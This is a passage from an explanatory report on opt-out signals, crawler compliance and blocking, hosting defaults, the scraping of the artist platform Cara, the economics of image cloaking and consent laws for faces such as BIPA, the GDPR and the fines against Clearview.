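The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, is trying to replace this assortment with a common vocabulary. One draft from its AI Preferences group defines uses such as search and AI training, and another explains how to attach preferences to robots.txt and page headers. Both were still drafts in September 2026, according to *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026). The group's charter excludes enforcement, so a finished standard would make the request clearer but would not force anyone to follow it.

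Another IETF group is working on Web Bot Auth, which lets a crawler sign its requests cryptographically. A site could then check that a crawler using the name GPTBot really comes from OpenAI. This helps honest operators prove who they are, but a dishonest one can leave out the signature. Where the law doesn't back opt-out signals, they work only if the crawler's operator chooses to respect them.

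### Which crawlers comply

Liu and colleagues used two small websites to test whether AI crawlers comply voluntarily. One site's robots.txt disallowed all crawlers, and the other's disallowed AI crawlers by name. Between September 2024 and March 2025, nine AI crawlers visited without being prompted by the researchers. The seven that obeyed belonged to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Common Crawl. Bytespider, run by TikTok's owner ByteDance, read the file and ignored it. ChatGPT-User visited once without reading the file, but it obeyed when the researchers asked ChatGPT to open the pages.

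Smaller operators did much worse. The researchers identified 23 third-party crawlers that apps in ChatGPT's store use to fetch web pages. Twenty never requested robots.txt, and only one both requested and respected it.

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) studied far more traffic in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*. They collected 3.9 million requests to 36 websites at their university, including some from 130 crawlers that identified themselves. On one busy site, they replaced robots.txt every two weeks with a stricter version. The first set a 30-second wait between pages, the second allowed crawlers into only one folder, and the third disallowed the whole site. Googlebot and seven other crawlers, most of them for search engines, were exempt from the last two. The table shows how often other kinds of crawler complied.

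| Type of crawler | 30-second wait | One folder only | Whole site closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI training | 56% | 35% | 77% |
| AI assistants | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| AI search | 90% | 67% | 35% |
| Headless browsers | 4% | 28% | 1% |

Scrapers often use headless browsers, which run without a visible window. Crawlers could still request robots.txt when the rest of the site was closed, so the 77% means that nearly a quarter of the training crawlers' requests were for forbidden pages.

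Kim and colleagues conclude that crawlers comply less as the rules get stricter, and average compliance across all the types they studied did fall from 62% to 31% and then 26%. But AI training crawlers and AI assistants complied best with the complete ban, the rule an artist is most likely to want. The 62% is also partly coincidental, because many crawlers already waited 30 seconds between pages before anyone asked them to.

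GPTBot, ClaudeBot and ChatGPT-User complied fully with the ban, while Bytespider complied only 3% of the time. Applebot had complied on Liu and colleagues' test sites but did so only 4% of the time in this study, so a crawler's compliance on one site is weak evidence that it will comply on another.

A new robots.txt rule can also take a long time to have any effect, because crawlers may keep following an older version of the file. On other sites in the study, fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked robots.txt at least once a week.

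### Refusing to serve the page

A server that blocks crawlers checks each request before answering it. The simplest method compares the user agent with a list of unwanted names. Other methods compare the visitor's IP address with those that AI companies publish, or look for technical signs that the browser is automated. The server can then respond to unwanted requests with an error, a puzzle, or fake pages.

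Liu and colleagues visited the 10,000 most popular websites under an ordinary browser's name and then under the names of two Anthropic crawlers. At least 14% of the sites blocked only the visits made under the crawlers' names. Just 2% of these blocking sites also restricted the two crawlers by name in robots.txt, so counts based on that file miss most of this blocking.

The researchers also tested a Cloudflare feature that lets site owners block AI crawlers with one click. They sent requests to their own site under about 600 crawler names. The feature stopped 17 of them, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot and Bytespider. It let Applebot and OpenAI's search crawler through, and it could not prevent Google or Meta from collecting training data. Cloudflare didn't publish the list of blocked names, so its customers could not know about these gaps. Only 5.7% of the popular Cloudflare sites in the study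 had the feature switched on.

This test shows which crawlers Cloudflare recognised by name in 2024, but not how often it would catch one that lied about its name. Cloudflare has since expanded its blocking. Since July 2025 it has asked the owners of new domains whether they want to block AI crawlers. It later announced that from 15 September 2026 it would block training crawlers and AI agents on new customers' pages that carry advertising, unless the owner objected.

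Blocking is also cruder than a signal because the crawler gets either the page or nothing. Google uses one crawler for both search and AI products, and Chowdhury reports that Google supplies about 88% of the visits that search engines and similar services send to websites. An illustrator who blocks Googlebot will disappear from the search results that lead clients to her. To stay in those results while refusing AI training, she still has to ask through Google-Extended and trust Google to comply.

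### Copies, reposts and disguised crawlers

Neither method can retrieve a copy that somebody has already taken. Both cover only the site that uses them, so if a fan reposts an illustration on another site, that site's settings apply. The woman in the running-club photo can't edit the club's robots.txt or turn on its crawler blocking, and she may not know that the page exists.

*Putting GenAI on Notice* calls robots.txt "a leaky solution" because it restricts only direct scraping. A company whose own crawler obeys robots.txt can still train on a dataset that someone else collected with a crawler that ignored it.

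Crawlers can also hide their identity. In August 2025 Cloudflare reported that Perplexity, an AI search company, was fetching pages from sites that had disallowed its crawler, using undeclared names and changing networks. Cloudflare sells protection against this behaviour, so it has an interest in publicising it, but there is other evidence of disguised crawlers. Kim and colleagues observed that almost all requests from a well-known crawler usually come from one network. They found 18 crawler names that occasionally appeared on other networks too, which suggests that somebody else was using them as a disguise. Googlebot's name appeared on more than 20 of those networks. It is a good disguise because many sites let Googlebot read everything.

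The number of impostors was small, but the university's security software had already filtered some out. The method also can't detect a crawler that poses as an ordinary person's browser. Canary tokens can be used to trace such crawlers. They are unique markers placed in a page so that their appearance elsewhere reveals who copied it. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) applies this idea to AI scrapers. A token can help identify the scraper, but only after it has copied the page.

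### What artists know and control

Most artists cannot use these tools. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists, about two-thirds of them professionals, and found that more than 97% wanted some way to block AI crawlers, but 59% had never heard of robots.txt.

The researchers gave a short explanation of robots.txt to participants who hadn't heard of it. Afterwards, 75% said they would probably use it, even though 77% doubted that AI companies would respect it. The explanation may have raised the 75% figure. In it, the researchers described the file as "an easy way for artists to protect their work" and told participants that over 90% of artists didn't know about it, though they also warned that some companies ignore it. They recruited participants through artists' professional networks and social circles, so people with strong views on AI may be overrepresented.

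In the survey, 83% of artists had already taken some action because of AI, and 71% of those used Glaze. UC San Diego's *How Can Visual Artists Protect Their Work from AI Crawlers?* reports that 60% had cut back on what they post and 51% shared only low-resolution images. Some had moved from Instagram to Cara, and one had left school for a year to reconsider their career. A reliable opt-out would make such sacrifices less necessary.

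Of the 38 artists who knew about robots.txt and had a personal website, 27 had not used it there, most commonly because they didn't know how. Nine said they had no control over the file.

To find out how common that problem is, Liu and colleagues examined 1,182 artists' websites listed by two American professional associations. Most used one of eight hosting services. The table shows what these services allowed before ArtStation changed its policy in 2026.

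| Host | Share of artists' sites | Control over robots.txt | Sites disallowing any AI crawler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squarespace | 20.7% | Switch for AI crawlers | 17% |
| ArtStation | 20.4% | None | 0% |
| Wix (paid) | 9.3% | Full editing | 0% |
| Adobe Portfolio | 4.8% | Switch for search engines only | 0% |
| Wix (free) | 3.5% | None | 0% |
| Weebly | 3.1% | Switch for search engines only | 0% |
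| Shopify | 1.7% | None | 0% |
| Carbonmade | 1.5% | None | 100% |

Of the hosts studied, Wix's paid service gave artists the most control over robots.txt, but none of them had edited the file. The researchers opened an account to try the controls and found them confusing. Carbonmade gave its customers no control over the file, but it disallowed GPTBot and CCBot for all of them.

Squarespace let artists opt out with a single switch, but only 49 of its 293 artists had used it. Many probably didn't know about it. Those who did might have overestimated it, because Squarespace told them that their sites "won't be scanned" to train AI models, when the switch only adds crawlers' names to robots.txt.

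A few hosts also blocked crawlers without being asked. Weebly refused requests from ClaudeBot and Bytespider, while ArtStation and Carbonmade gave automated visitors puzzles to solve.

### Who sets the signal

Lawenda's study shows that opt-out signals depend heavily on the host's choice. In October 2026, Lawenda collected these signals from 3.4 million websites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany. The share opting out of AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. To work out who had written each signal, Lawenda compared the files with the templates that hosting companies and shop platforms use.

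Vendor defaults accounted for 78% of the Czech opt-outs, 71% of the Slovak ones and 15–20% in the other three countries. The Czech and Slovak figures are so high because of Shoptet, a platform for online shops whose default setting allows search but disallows AI training. Archived pages suggest that Shoptet introduced this setting in a single update in August or September 2026. Without it, the Czech opt-out rate would have been 0.84%.

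Settings enabled by default were active on 60% to 95% of a vendor's sites, with the highest share at IdoSell, a Polish shop platform. Settings that owners had to switch on were active on at most 2.1%. Squarespace's switch, which 17% of the artists in the earlier study had used, was on at 0.19% of Squarespace sites in Lawenda's five countries. Artists seem much more likely than other site owners to look for such a switch, although the two samples differ in date and place.

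The study probably overstates the share of opt-outs that come from defaults. Lawenda took the list of sites from Common Crawl, which rarely records sites that block its crawler, and the owners of those sites are more likely to have set their own opt-outs. In a random sample of registered Slovak domains, defaults accounted for only 30% of opt-outs, and 4.3% of working sites opted out, compared with 2.9% on the Common Crawl list. Blocking by Cloudflare and similar services also does not appear in the files that Lawenda collected.

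Lawenda calls a signal that a platform sets for its customers *delegated consent* and asks whose decision it expresses. A shopkeeper who has never seen the setting hasn't decided anything, and might be glad for an AI assistant to recommend the shop. Many businesses want that kind of attention. Mehri and colleagues, whose company sells measurements of businesses' visibility in AI answers, found that only 3.2% of 569 start-ups' sites disallowed any training crawler. A site's owner also may not own its pictures, so a client who publishes an illustration could opt out, or fail to, without consulting the illustrator.

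Sites sometimes reverse a deliberate opt-out. Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 popular sites removed their restrictions on GPTBot. Many belonged to publishers that had signed licensing deals with OpenAI and had opted out because they didn't want to give their material away for free.

But silence is no better evidence of a choice. An artist who has never heard of robots.txt has not agreed to AI training by leaving the file alone. If most people keep whatever setting they are given, the platform has to consider which mistake does more harm. A shopkeeper whom the platform opts out by mistake can change the setting later, but an artist can't recall copies made while the work was left open by mistake. This is a strong argument for opting users out by default on sites for artists, most of whom want that default. The argument is weaker for shops, where a default that also blocked AI search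 could cost the owner sales.

Asking each customer at registration whether to allow AI crawlers, as Cloudflare does with new domains, would give clearer evidence of the customer's decision. Existing customers would have to be asked separately, and many might not respond. European courts have also not settled whether a platform's default counts as the creator's own reservation of rights.

### ArtStation's new default

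ArtStation, where many video-game artists keep their portfolios, introduced a NoAI tag in December 2022 but left artists to switch it on. In *NoAI Tagging on Projects* (2022), ArtStation explained that it didn't want to "become a gatekeeper" whose terms stifled AI research, and that an artist who left the tag off was neither allowing nor forbidding AI training. PC Gamer's *ArtStation will allow artists to opt out of AI programs* reports that Nanitchkov, the illustrator behind a "No AI" logo, wanted the tag on by default and worried about the images that AI tools had already collected.

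The default changed almost four years later, after Epic Games sold ArtStation to KitBash, a 3D-art company. In September 2026 ArtStation turned the tag on for every new project and added it to existing ones, as 80 Level reported in *ArtStation Will Block AI Crawlers From Scraping Artists' Work*. Artists who want to allow training can turn it off. ArtStation is also working with Cloudflare to block known AI crawlers while letting in ordinary search engines, so studios and clients can find the portfolios.

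The blocking may matter more than the tag. Liu's and Kim's teams tested compliance with robots.txt, so their results don't show whether crawlers obey NoAI tags. ArtStation admits that it can't stop all scraping of public artwork. The change also comes late for older work. Plunkett (2026), in *ArtStation Has New Owners*, describes artists' reactions as mostly between "finally" and "fine, but it's too late", and assumes that companies have been scraping the site for years.

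Still, about a fifth of the artists' sites in Liu and colleagues' sample were on ArtStation, and none of those artists could have edited robots.txt themselves. The new default covers such artists without requiring them to learn about crawlers. However, a new owner adopted it voluntarily, and a later owner could reverse it.

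## Costs, deterrence and who carries the burden

Well before September 2026, artists had an alternative to ArtStation that opposed AI training by default. Zhang Jingna launched Cara in 2023, and it now has 1.5 million registered users. Creative Bloq's *The rise of Cara* explains that the site automatically adds NoAI tags to users' work and has Glaze built in. Three people scraped the site in August 2026 despite these protections.

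### The scraping of Cara

The first scraper, nicknamed Heft, took more than 12 million images. He announced it as a "fun project" on a Reddit forum for supporters of AI art, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore photographer devastated after 12 million images on anti-AI art platform scraped* (2026). He said he had collected 12 terabytes for about ten dollars and was working on ways to defeat Glaze and Nightshade. PCWPlus, the Hungarian technology site that reported these figures in *Egy Reddit-felhasználó azt állítja, sikeresen ellopta a Cara teljes adatbázisát*, doubted that one person could copy so much so cheaply and suspected a provocation. But Nanda reports that Heft later apologised and took the data down, so the scraping itself seems to have been real, although the ten-dollar figure is still only his own claim.

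Zhang funds Cara herself and runs it with volunteers. Heft's scraping added "a few thousand dollars" to her server fees. If both figures are right, the scraping cost her hundreds of times as much as it cost him.

A second person, who had never scraped a site before, used generative AI tools to copy the idea and released the images on Hugging Face. The images were still there on 25 August, despite many requests to remove them. Zhang had reported a third scraper three days earlier. She said her hair was falling out in clumps, partly from the stress, and started a fund for legal action that had raised US$70,000 by then.

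### When an imperfect tool is enough

Cara acknowledges in its FAQ that NoAI tags won't deter someone determined to ignore them. The case for such tools is that they can help without being unbreakable.

In *The Fantasy of Opting Out*, Brunton and Nissenbaum defend *obfuscation*, which means adding misleading or ambiguous data to make surveillance harder. They compare it to a spider that fills its web with crude decoys of itself. The decoys don't fool a wasp for long, but the spider needs only a second or two to escape. Cloaks and poison can work the same way. An artist who cloaks a picture immediately gets whatever protection the cloak offers, in any country and without a lawyer.

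Cost determines whether that protection is enough. Let V be the value of a file to a model builder, C₀ the cost of using it unprotected, and C₁ the cost of using it once the user has protected it. The tool deters the builder when

C₀ < V < C₁.

If the file's value to the builder (V) is below the cost of using it unprotected (C₀), the builder would have left it alone anyway. If V is above the cost of using it with protection (C₁), the builder pays the extra cost and uses it. A tool that experts can break is still useful if V falls between C₀ and C₁ for many builders.

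Cloaking may deter a lone imitator. The student who copied Hollie Mengert's style spent very little time or money. If her pictures had been cloaked, his model would probably have been worse, and he would have had to work out why, find purification software and train again. A hobbyist might give up or choose another illustrator. But somebody who sells imitations would learn how to purify pictures once and then do it for every artist.

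Each picture is worth very little to a company that collects millions of them, so even a small extra cost might exceed V. But the company can spread a countermeasure's cost over all the pictures it makes usable. A countermeasure that costs $200,000 to develop adds $2 per picture if it works on 100,000 pictures, but only a fifth of a cent if it works on 100 million. Popular tools are therefore more worth breaking than obscure ones. The company may also decide to leave cloaked pictures out, which would satisfy many artists.

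A determined harasser is much harder to deter. He wants pictures of one particular person, so he is unlikely to switch to an easier target, and he may care far more about hurting her than about how long it takes. If one image editor fails, he can try another editor or photo. A cloak might stop a classmate who acts on impulse and loses interest after a spoiled result, but it is less likely to stop a former partner with a grudge. The people in the most danger therefore often face the harassers whom a tool is least likely to deter.

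V is also fixed in the condition, but protection can make a target more attractive. In his post, Heft boasted that he had scraped "an anti-AI art platform". He also thought it was acceptable to use the images to develop new models, so the challenge may not have been his main motive. Even so, a defence that deters a company by raising its costs can attract someone who enjoys breaking it.

### Paying per file and paying per tool

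An invented example shows how the costs grow. Suppose 100,000 artists each cloak 50 pictures and spend five minutes on each one:

100,000 × 50 × 5 minutes = 25 million minutes, or about 417,000 hours.

Suppose a builder then spends 2,000 hours developing a countermeasure that works on all five million pictures. The artists have spent more than 200 times as long. If the tool's developers release an improved version, the artists have to start again, while the builder needs only one more countermeasure. After four such updates, the artists have spent more than two million hours and the builder 10,000.

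The tool's developers may need no more time for each round than the builder does. The contest is still lopsided, because users must also do their own work and repeat it for every file. That work can't protect copies the builder already has, because the builder moves second and can adapt to the defence.

If a host automatically cloaked each picture during upload and the artist spent only five seconds on it, the total would fall from 417,000 hours to about 7,000, but the host would pay for the computing. Cara's built-in version of Glaze is a step in this direction, though it adds to the costs of a site that already depends on its founder's money.

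The builder may also have to pay to clean each file. Suppose purification takes one minute per picture, as it does with EditorClean, and a graphics card costs 30 cents an hour. Cleaning five million pictures would then cost $25,000, or half a cent each. That is little for a large company, but cleaning five billion pictures would cost $25 million, and a mass scraper might decide that many aren't worth cleaning. But this would happen only if almost everyone used a cloak, because a builder can run a detector first and clean only the pictures it flags. A faster purifier would also reduce the cost.

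Users could therefore win an arms race of this kind if protecting a file became almost free while removing the protection became expensive.

### How one person's protection affects others

Protection can also help or harm people who don't use it. A thief who sees a barbed-wire fence may rob the house next door. If thieves can't tell which houses have protection, they may steal less from all of them.

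Ayres and Levitt tested the effect of hidden protection in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (1998) by studying LoJack, a small radio transmitter hidden inside a car. When the owner reports a theft, the police activate the transmitter remotely and follow its signal. Thieves can't tell from the outside whether a car has LoJack, so installing it doesn't make them any less likely to choose that car.

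LoJack reached Massachusetts in 1986 and 11 more markets by the end of 1994. The figures in NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997) suggest that most of the benefit went to people who had not bought it:

| Measure | Finding |
|---|---|
| Stolen cars recovered | 95% with LoJack, about 60% overall |
| Average loss per theft | $1,000 with LoJack, about $4,000 without |
| Fall in car theft after LoJack's arrival | 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark, almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach |
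| Thefts prevented in central cities | One a year for every three LoJacks |
| Buyer's or insurer's share of the total benefit | Less than 10% |

Other changes may have contributed to the fall in thefts in each city, so the estimate of one theft prevented for every three devices is more useful. Ayres and Levitt also calculated that an extra LoJack in a high-crime area brought society benefits worth up to 15 times its cost. Too few people bought one because buyers received so little of that benefit.

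LoJack worked even though only about 2% of cars had it. At that rate, a workshop that dismantles 50 stolen cars a year has a 64% chance of receiving at least one with a transmitter, and a single signal can lead the police to the whole operation. In Los Angeles alone, LoJack led police to break up 53 such workshops.

Thieves in Mexico could find out which cars had LoJack, because Ford installed it in certain new models in four states and its dealers advertised which ones. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, found that the risk of theft for these cars fell by 48%, which meant about 119 fewer thefts a year. Thefts of the same models in states without LoJack rose by about 22. Visible protection therefore shifted almost a fifth of the prevented thefts onto other owners, but total thefts still fell.

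Art and face cloaks resemble the Mexican case more than the American one, because a builder can use a detector to find the pictures that carry them. An imitator who would accept any good watercolour style can pick an artist who doesn't use a cloak, perhaps because that artist has never heard of one. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. Such switching matters less with mass scrapers, because they can copy everyone's pictures and don't choose between victims.

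Nightshade's developers hope for something closer to the American result with LoJack, in which model builders who can't tell which pictures are poisoned become more careful with everyone's work. LightShed makes that less likely because it detects the poison. Even undetected, one poisoned picture has almost no effect on a model, whereas one LoJack can lead the police to a workshop.

The most important difference is the threat of punishment. In an early draft of the Mexican research, Gonzalez-Navarro (2008), in *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, assumed that a thief steals a car if

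B(1 − P) − J · P ≥ C.

B is the payment for the car, P is the chance of getting caught or losing the car before delivery, J is the cost to the thief of going to jail, and C is the cost of the attempt. With invented values of 1,000 for B, 5,000 for J and 100 for C, the thief gives up once P is above 15%. Without jail, J is zero, and he gives up only once P is above 90%.

A cloak can raise P or C, but it adds nothing to J, and a builder who fails can try again. LoJack worked with the police, who made arrests three times as often when a stolen car had the device. This is good evidence for private devices that help the authorities enforce a law, but weaker evidence for devices that have to work alone.

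Zhang and Heft are now developing Lantern, a tool that is more like LoJack, the tracker for stolen cars, than like a cloak. Nanda reports that it will help artists find out whether somebody has scraped their work and where the copies are. Artists could use this information in a lawsuit if the law gives them a claim.

### The argument against shifting the burden

Critics of personal protection object that it gives the work to the wrong people. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

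1. People can't manage the risks to their own data well, even if they try.
2. Others can often prevent the harm at a lower cost.
3. Whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply should have to do so.
4. Making people responsible for their own protection leads others to blame them when it fails.

The critics conclude that rules should require model builders and platforms to prevent misuse, so that users don't have to.

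Solove (2013), in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, gives several reasons to accept the claim about individuals. Too many organisations collect data for anyone to deal with each of them separately. Much of the harm comes from combining information that different organisations collected over time, and people can't weigh that risk without knowing how others will use the data later. The woman in the running-club photo would have had to foresee that a face-search company would exist and that a stranger with a phone would use it.

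Solove's criticism applies to software, but its original target is laws that give people rights over their data and leave them to make the decisions. Ten years later, in *The Limitations of Privacy Rights*, he argued that individual rights put too much responsibility on people when the problem is systematic, and that people lack the time and expertise to use them well. A law that lets artists opt out of AI training one company at a time could therefore burden them in the same way that cloaking software does. The argument favours duties on companies over rights that users have to exercise themselves.

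The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that responsibility should fall on whoever can prevent harm most cheaply, a party he called the *cheapest cost avoider*. The test concerns cost, not moral guilt. In the invented example, users spent 417,000 hours on protection that a host might have provided with one change to its software. A builder could also have left out pictures by artists who had not agreed, though its dataset would have been smaller. IAI's *Privacy and the Dark Side of Control* makes a related complaint, that companies use the appeal of personal control to shift risk onto people who are badly placed to understand it.

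Sometimes, though, the cheapest cost avoider is the user rather than a company. An artist who wants to keep one unfinished painting secret can do so most easily by not posting it. No platform can know which family photo a person would be most upset to see altered. Users sometimes have information that nobody else has, and protection that depends on it has to start with them.

Platforms also differ greatly in what they can afford. In *The Great Scrape* (2025), Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argue that websites should have a duty to protect personal data from scraping, and compare a failure to do so with leaving the back door open. Meta, they note, has a team of more than 100 people working on the problem, whereas Cara has volunteers. A duty that Meta could easily meet might force Cara to close, leaving artists with fewer places to go. In Cara's case, the scrapers or the site hosting the copied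 images could have prevented harm more cheaply.

Some evidence supports the claim about blame. Solove objected when California's privacy agency ran a newspaper advertisement telling people that "the ball is in your court". In his post, which PogoWasRight republished, he warned that this gives people a job they are ill-equipped to do and leads to blaming them when they fail.

A Reddit user quoted by AsiaOne similarly compared Cara to a house with a sign against burglars but an unlocked door, and said that this was "basically asking for trouble". Zhang replied, "A door not being bank vault-strong isn't an invitation to violate." The PCWPlus reporter said that demanding artists do ever more to protect themselves was victim-blaming.

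These comments don't show how common such blame is, and other members of the same forum condemned the scraping. Offering people defensive tools also doesn't excuse the misuse those tools are meant to prevent. But victims of image abuse could still be blamed for not using them. The girls whose classmates made nude images from a softball photo had done nothing unusual, yet if cloaking apps became common, a school or a court might start to ask why their parents had not used one.

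Richards and Hartzog (2017), in *Privacy's Trust Gap*, raise a political objection to relying on obfuscation. They accept that it can make surveillance harder and help people who have no other option. But they call the result "second-best", because the least powerful people have to obtain it for themselves, and they fear that relying on it means giving up on legal reform too early. They also point out that even people who protect themselves have to trust the designers of their tools and often need other people's cooperation. Artists who use Glaze, for example, have to rely on developers who keep the code closed.

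### False security

A weak tool can do more harm than no tool if it persuades people to take risks they would otherwise avoid. Hönig and colleagues criticised Glaze for this reason, and another Reddit user criticised Cara for the same reason, saying that artists who relied on the site were "under false security".

Whether the user ends up worse off depends on how well the tool works and how much more the user posts. Suppose a tool prevents a share e of the misuse that each picture would otherwise suffer, and the user posts n times as many pictures as before. Total misuse rises if

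n > 1 / (1 − e).

If the tool prevents 40% of misuse, an artist can post up to about 1.7 times as many pictures before she suffers more misuse than she did without it. If she used to post ten a month, she would still be better off posting 16, but not 17. If she wrongly believed that the tool prevented 90%, she might post 100 a month expecting no more misuse than before, and suffer six times as much.

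This calculation leaves out the benefits of posting. An artist who wins more clients by posting may be better off even if imitators copy more of her work. The calculation also treats all pictures alike, although someone hiding from a stalker could suffer serious harm from just one.

The surveys of artists don't show that people who have protection post more, which the argument depends on. In Liu and colleagues' survey, using Glaze and posting less were both so common that some artists must have done both. Perhaps those artists would have posted even less without Glaze, or perhaps people who worry most about AI take every precaution available. To test this, researchers would have to give some artists a tool and compare their later posts with those of artists who didn't get it.

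Law can also create false security. An artist may trust an opt-out right that no authority enforces, or a company's promise to delete data it has already passed on. Clear warnings about a tool's limits would reduce the risk, but some people accused Cara of misleading its users even after it published such a warning.

### Three replies in defence of personal tools

One reply is that personal defences preserve autonomy. Solove himself sees a dilemma, because people often don't meaningfully consent to the use of their data, but a law that decides for them denies them a choice even more directly. Some artists are happy to let companies train on their work, and others would agree for a fee. A cloak lets each artist decide for each picture. This is a good argument against imposing one rule on everyone, but a less persuasive defence of current tools, because artists who can't find out whether a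 cloak works can't make an informed choice about relying on it.

Another reply is that people need not protect themselves alone. *POTs* (Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues, 2018) describes protective optimization technologies, which let people affected by a system resist it from outside, without its operator's cooperation. Such a tool may remove a harm, reduce it or shift it to where it does less damage. If the operator tries to defeat the tool, that reaction can expose how the operator uses its power.

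Some of these tools work only if many people use them. AdNauseam, for instance, tries to fill advertisers' records with false information by clicking on every advertisement a person sees, but one person's clicks would make no noticeable difference.

Kulynych and colleagues also show how a community might act together. Waze, a navigation app, sent drivers through Leonia, a New Jersey town beside a bridge into New York, whenever the highway was slow. The town briefly closed its roads to outsiders, but this turned out to be illegal. The researchers used a map of the town to calculate the cheapest set of streets to slow down, for instance with speed bumps or traffic lights, so that the route through town would take longer than the highway.

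In the researchers' model, Waze normally started sending drivers through Leonia when highway traffic slowed to below about 31 miles per hour. If the town could make selected streets take up to 75% longer to drive, Waze would not divert drivers until highway traffic slowed to about 19 miles per hour. Residents' journeys would also be slower, and the other drivers would stay in the queue on the highway. The researchers tested the plan only on a computer.

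The example supports the appeal to solidarity, since a town can plan and share costs in ways a single household can't. It also shows that collective protection may push a problem onto other people. Cara is a different kind of collective effort, in which more than a million artists joined a site that shared their views. But gathering their work in one place also gave Heft a single target with 12 million images.

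The strongest argument for personal technical defences is that many people have no better option. Brunton and Nissenbaum argue that refusing to take part in data collection is possible in theory but increasingly difficult in practice, because people who refuse lose access to work, credit and ordinary services. The abstract of *Vernacular Resistance to Data Collection and Analysis* describes adding bad data as a way to waste the collector's time or money when refusal isn't practical. Similarly, independent artists can keep their work away from scrapers by not publishing it, but then potential clients won't see it either.

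Existing law may offer artists little protection. Nanda reports that scraping public data for AI training is not clearly illegal in the United States. In Singapore, under official guidance from July 2026, organisations developing generative AI may scrape publicly available personal data without consent. Even if new legislation would be better than Glaze, an artist there cannot rely on it yet.

Richards and Hartzog would reply that people should therefore campaign for better law, and that such campaigns have succeeded before. But people can do both. While building Cara, Zhang has also lobbied for stronger copyright law for four years, joined two class actions over AI and copyright, and won a lawsuit in 2024 against a painter who had copied one of her photographs. After the scraping, she asked where the lawmakers were who could help. She is an unusually committed campaigner, so most users may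 still install a tool and stop there, but years of working on technical protection did not weaken her demand for legal protection.

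## Consent rules for faces

A consent rule could protect the woman in the running-club photo where cloaks and crawler blocking can't. A company would need her permission before turning her face into searchable data, even if she didn't know that the photo or the company existed.

### Written permission in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (BIPA, 2008) covers fingerprints, voiceprints, eye scans and scans of hand or face geometry. It excludes photographs, so the running club may post its picture, and the Act's duties fall on whoever computes an embedding from it. Before collecting such data, a private company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and must get a written release. Even with a release, it may not sell the data. It must also publish a schedule for deleting the data no later than three years after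 the person's last contact with the company.

Anyone whose rights a company violates can sue. The company owes $1,000 if it was negligent and $5,000 if it acted recklessly or on purpose, or the person's actual loss if that is greater. The winner can also recover legal fees. The fixed sums matter because a person would struggle to prove how much they lost because a stranger could find out their name.

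In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that every scan was a separate violation. As Wyrick's *Illinois Adopts Business-Favorable Amendment to Biometric Information Privacy Act* explains, the court acknowledged that this could lead to ruinous awards but left the problem to the legislature. Duane Morris' *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively* gives the example of Reginald Clay, who said the Union Pacific railway had made him scan his fingerprint about 1,500 times to enter its facilities. At $5,000 a scan, he could have claimed $7.5 million.

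Illinois amended its Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) in August 2024 so that repeated collection of the same data from the same person by the same method counts as one violation. In April 2026, a federal appeals court applied this limit to lawsuits already under way, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026).

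### The European rules

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to biometric data used to identify a person. Article 9 forbids companies to process this data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. National regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. People can also sue for compensation, but they have to show that they suffered damage, since the GDPR doesn't set a fixed sum like the $1,000 available under Illinois law.

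Article 5(1)(e) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that create or expand face-recognition databases through untargeted scraping of pictures from the internet or CCTV. "Untargeted" means collecting everybody's face rather than looking for one particular person. The ban is stricter than a consent rule because a company can't make the scraping lawful by showing that a few people agreed. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover.

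The GDPR applies to a company outside the EU if it monitors the behaviour of people inside the EU. The AI Act mostly applies if the company supplies its system in the EU or somebody uses the results there. An American company that scrapes photos of European faces and sells searches only to American police might therefore break the GDPR but escape the AI Act's ban.

### Clearview's growth and the fines

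In Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog* (2024), Clearview AI says it has no premises or customers in the EU and isn't subject to the GDPR. Four EU regulators disagreed and fined it. The table lists their decisions alongside the size of its database.

| Year | Images in the database | Action against Clearview |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | More than 3 billion | First US lawsuits, after a New York Times exposé |
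| 2022 | More than 20 billion | Italy, Greece and France fine it €20 million each; the UK fines it £7.5 million |
| 2023 | | France adds €5.2 million for non-compliance |
| 2024 | More than 30 billion | The Netherlands fines it €30.5 million |
| 2025 | More than 60 billion, by its own count | Criminal complaint in Austria |

The 2022 figure comes from the French regulator's announcement, reprinted in Bank of Cyprus' *Facial recognition 20 million euros penalty against CLEARVIEW AI*. Hunton's *Dutch Regulator Fines Clearview AI 30.5 Million Euros* reports the 2024 figure from the Dutch regulator. Brasseur (2022) reported the Italian and Greek fines. The EU penalties total €95.7 million.

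Clearview does not seem to have paid any of it. The French and Greek fines were unpaid in September 2024, according to Computable's *AP legt Clearview miljoenenboete op voor illegale gezichtsherkenning* (2024). A year later the privacy group noyb said that Clearview had not challenged the EU decisions and was simply ignoring them. noyb is campaigning against the company, but regulators have also recorded its failure to respond. CNIL's *Deliberation of the Restricted Committee No. SAN-2022-019 of 17 October 2022* (2022) notes that Clearview received its summons to the French hearing and sent nobody. France then ordered it to stop collecting data on people in the country without a legal basis and to delete what it had. Clearview had two months to show that it had complied but sent no proof, according to EDPB's *Facial recognition*.

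Two people who tried to use their individual rights also had no success. EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview* lists, among other breaches, Clearview's failure to answer when they asked what data it held on them.

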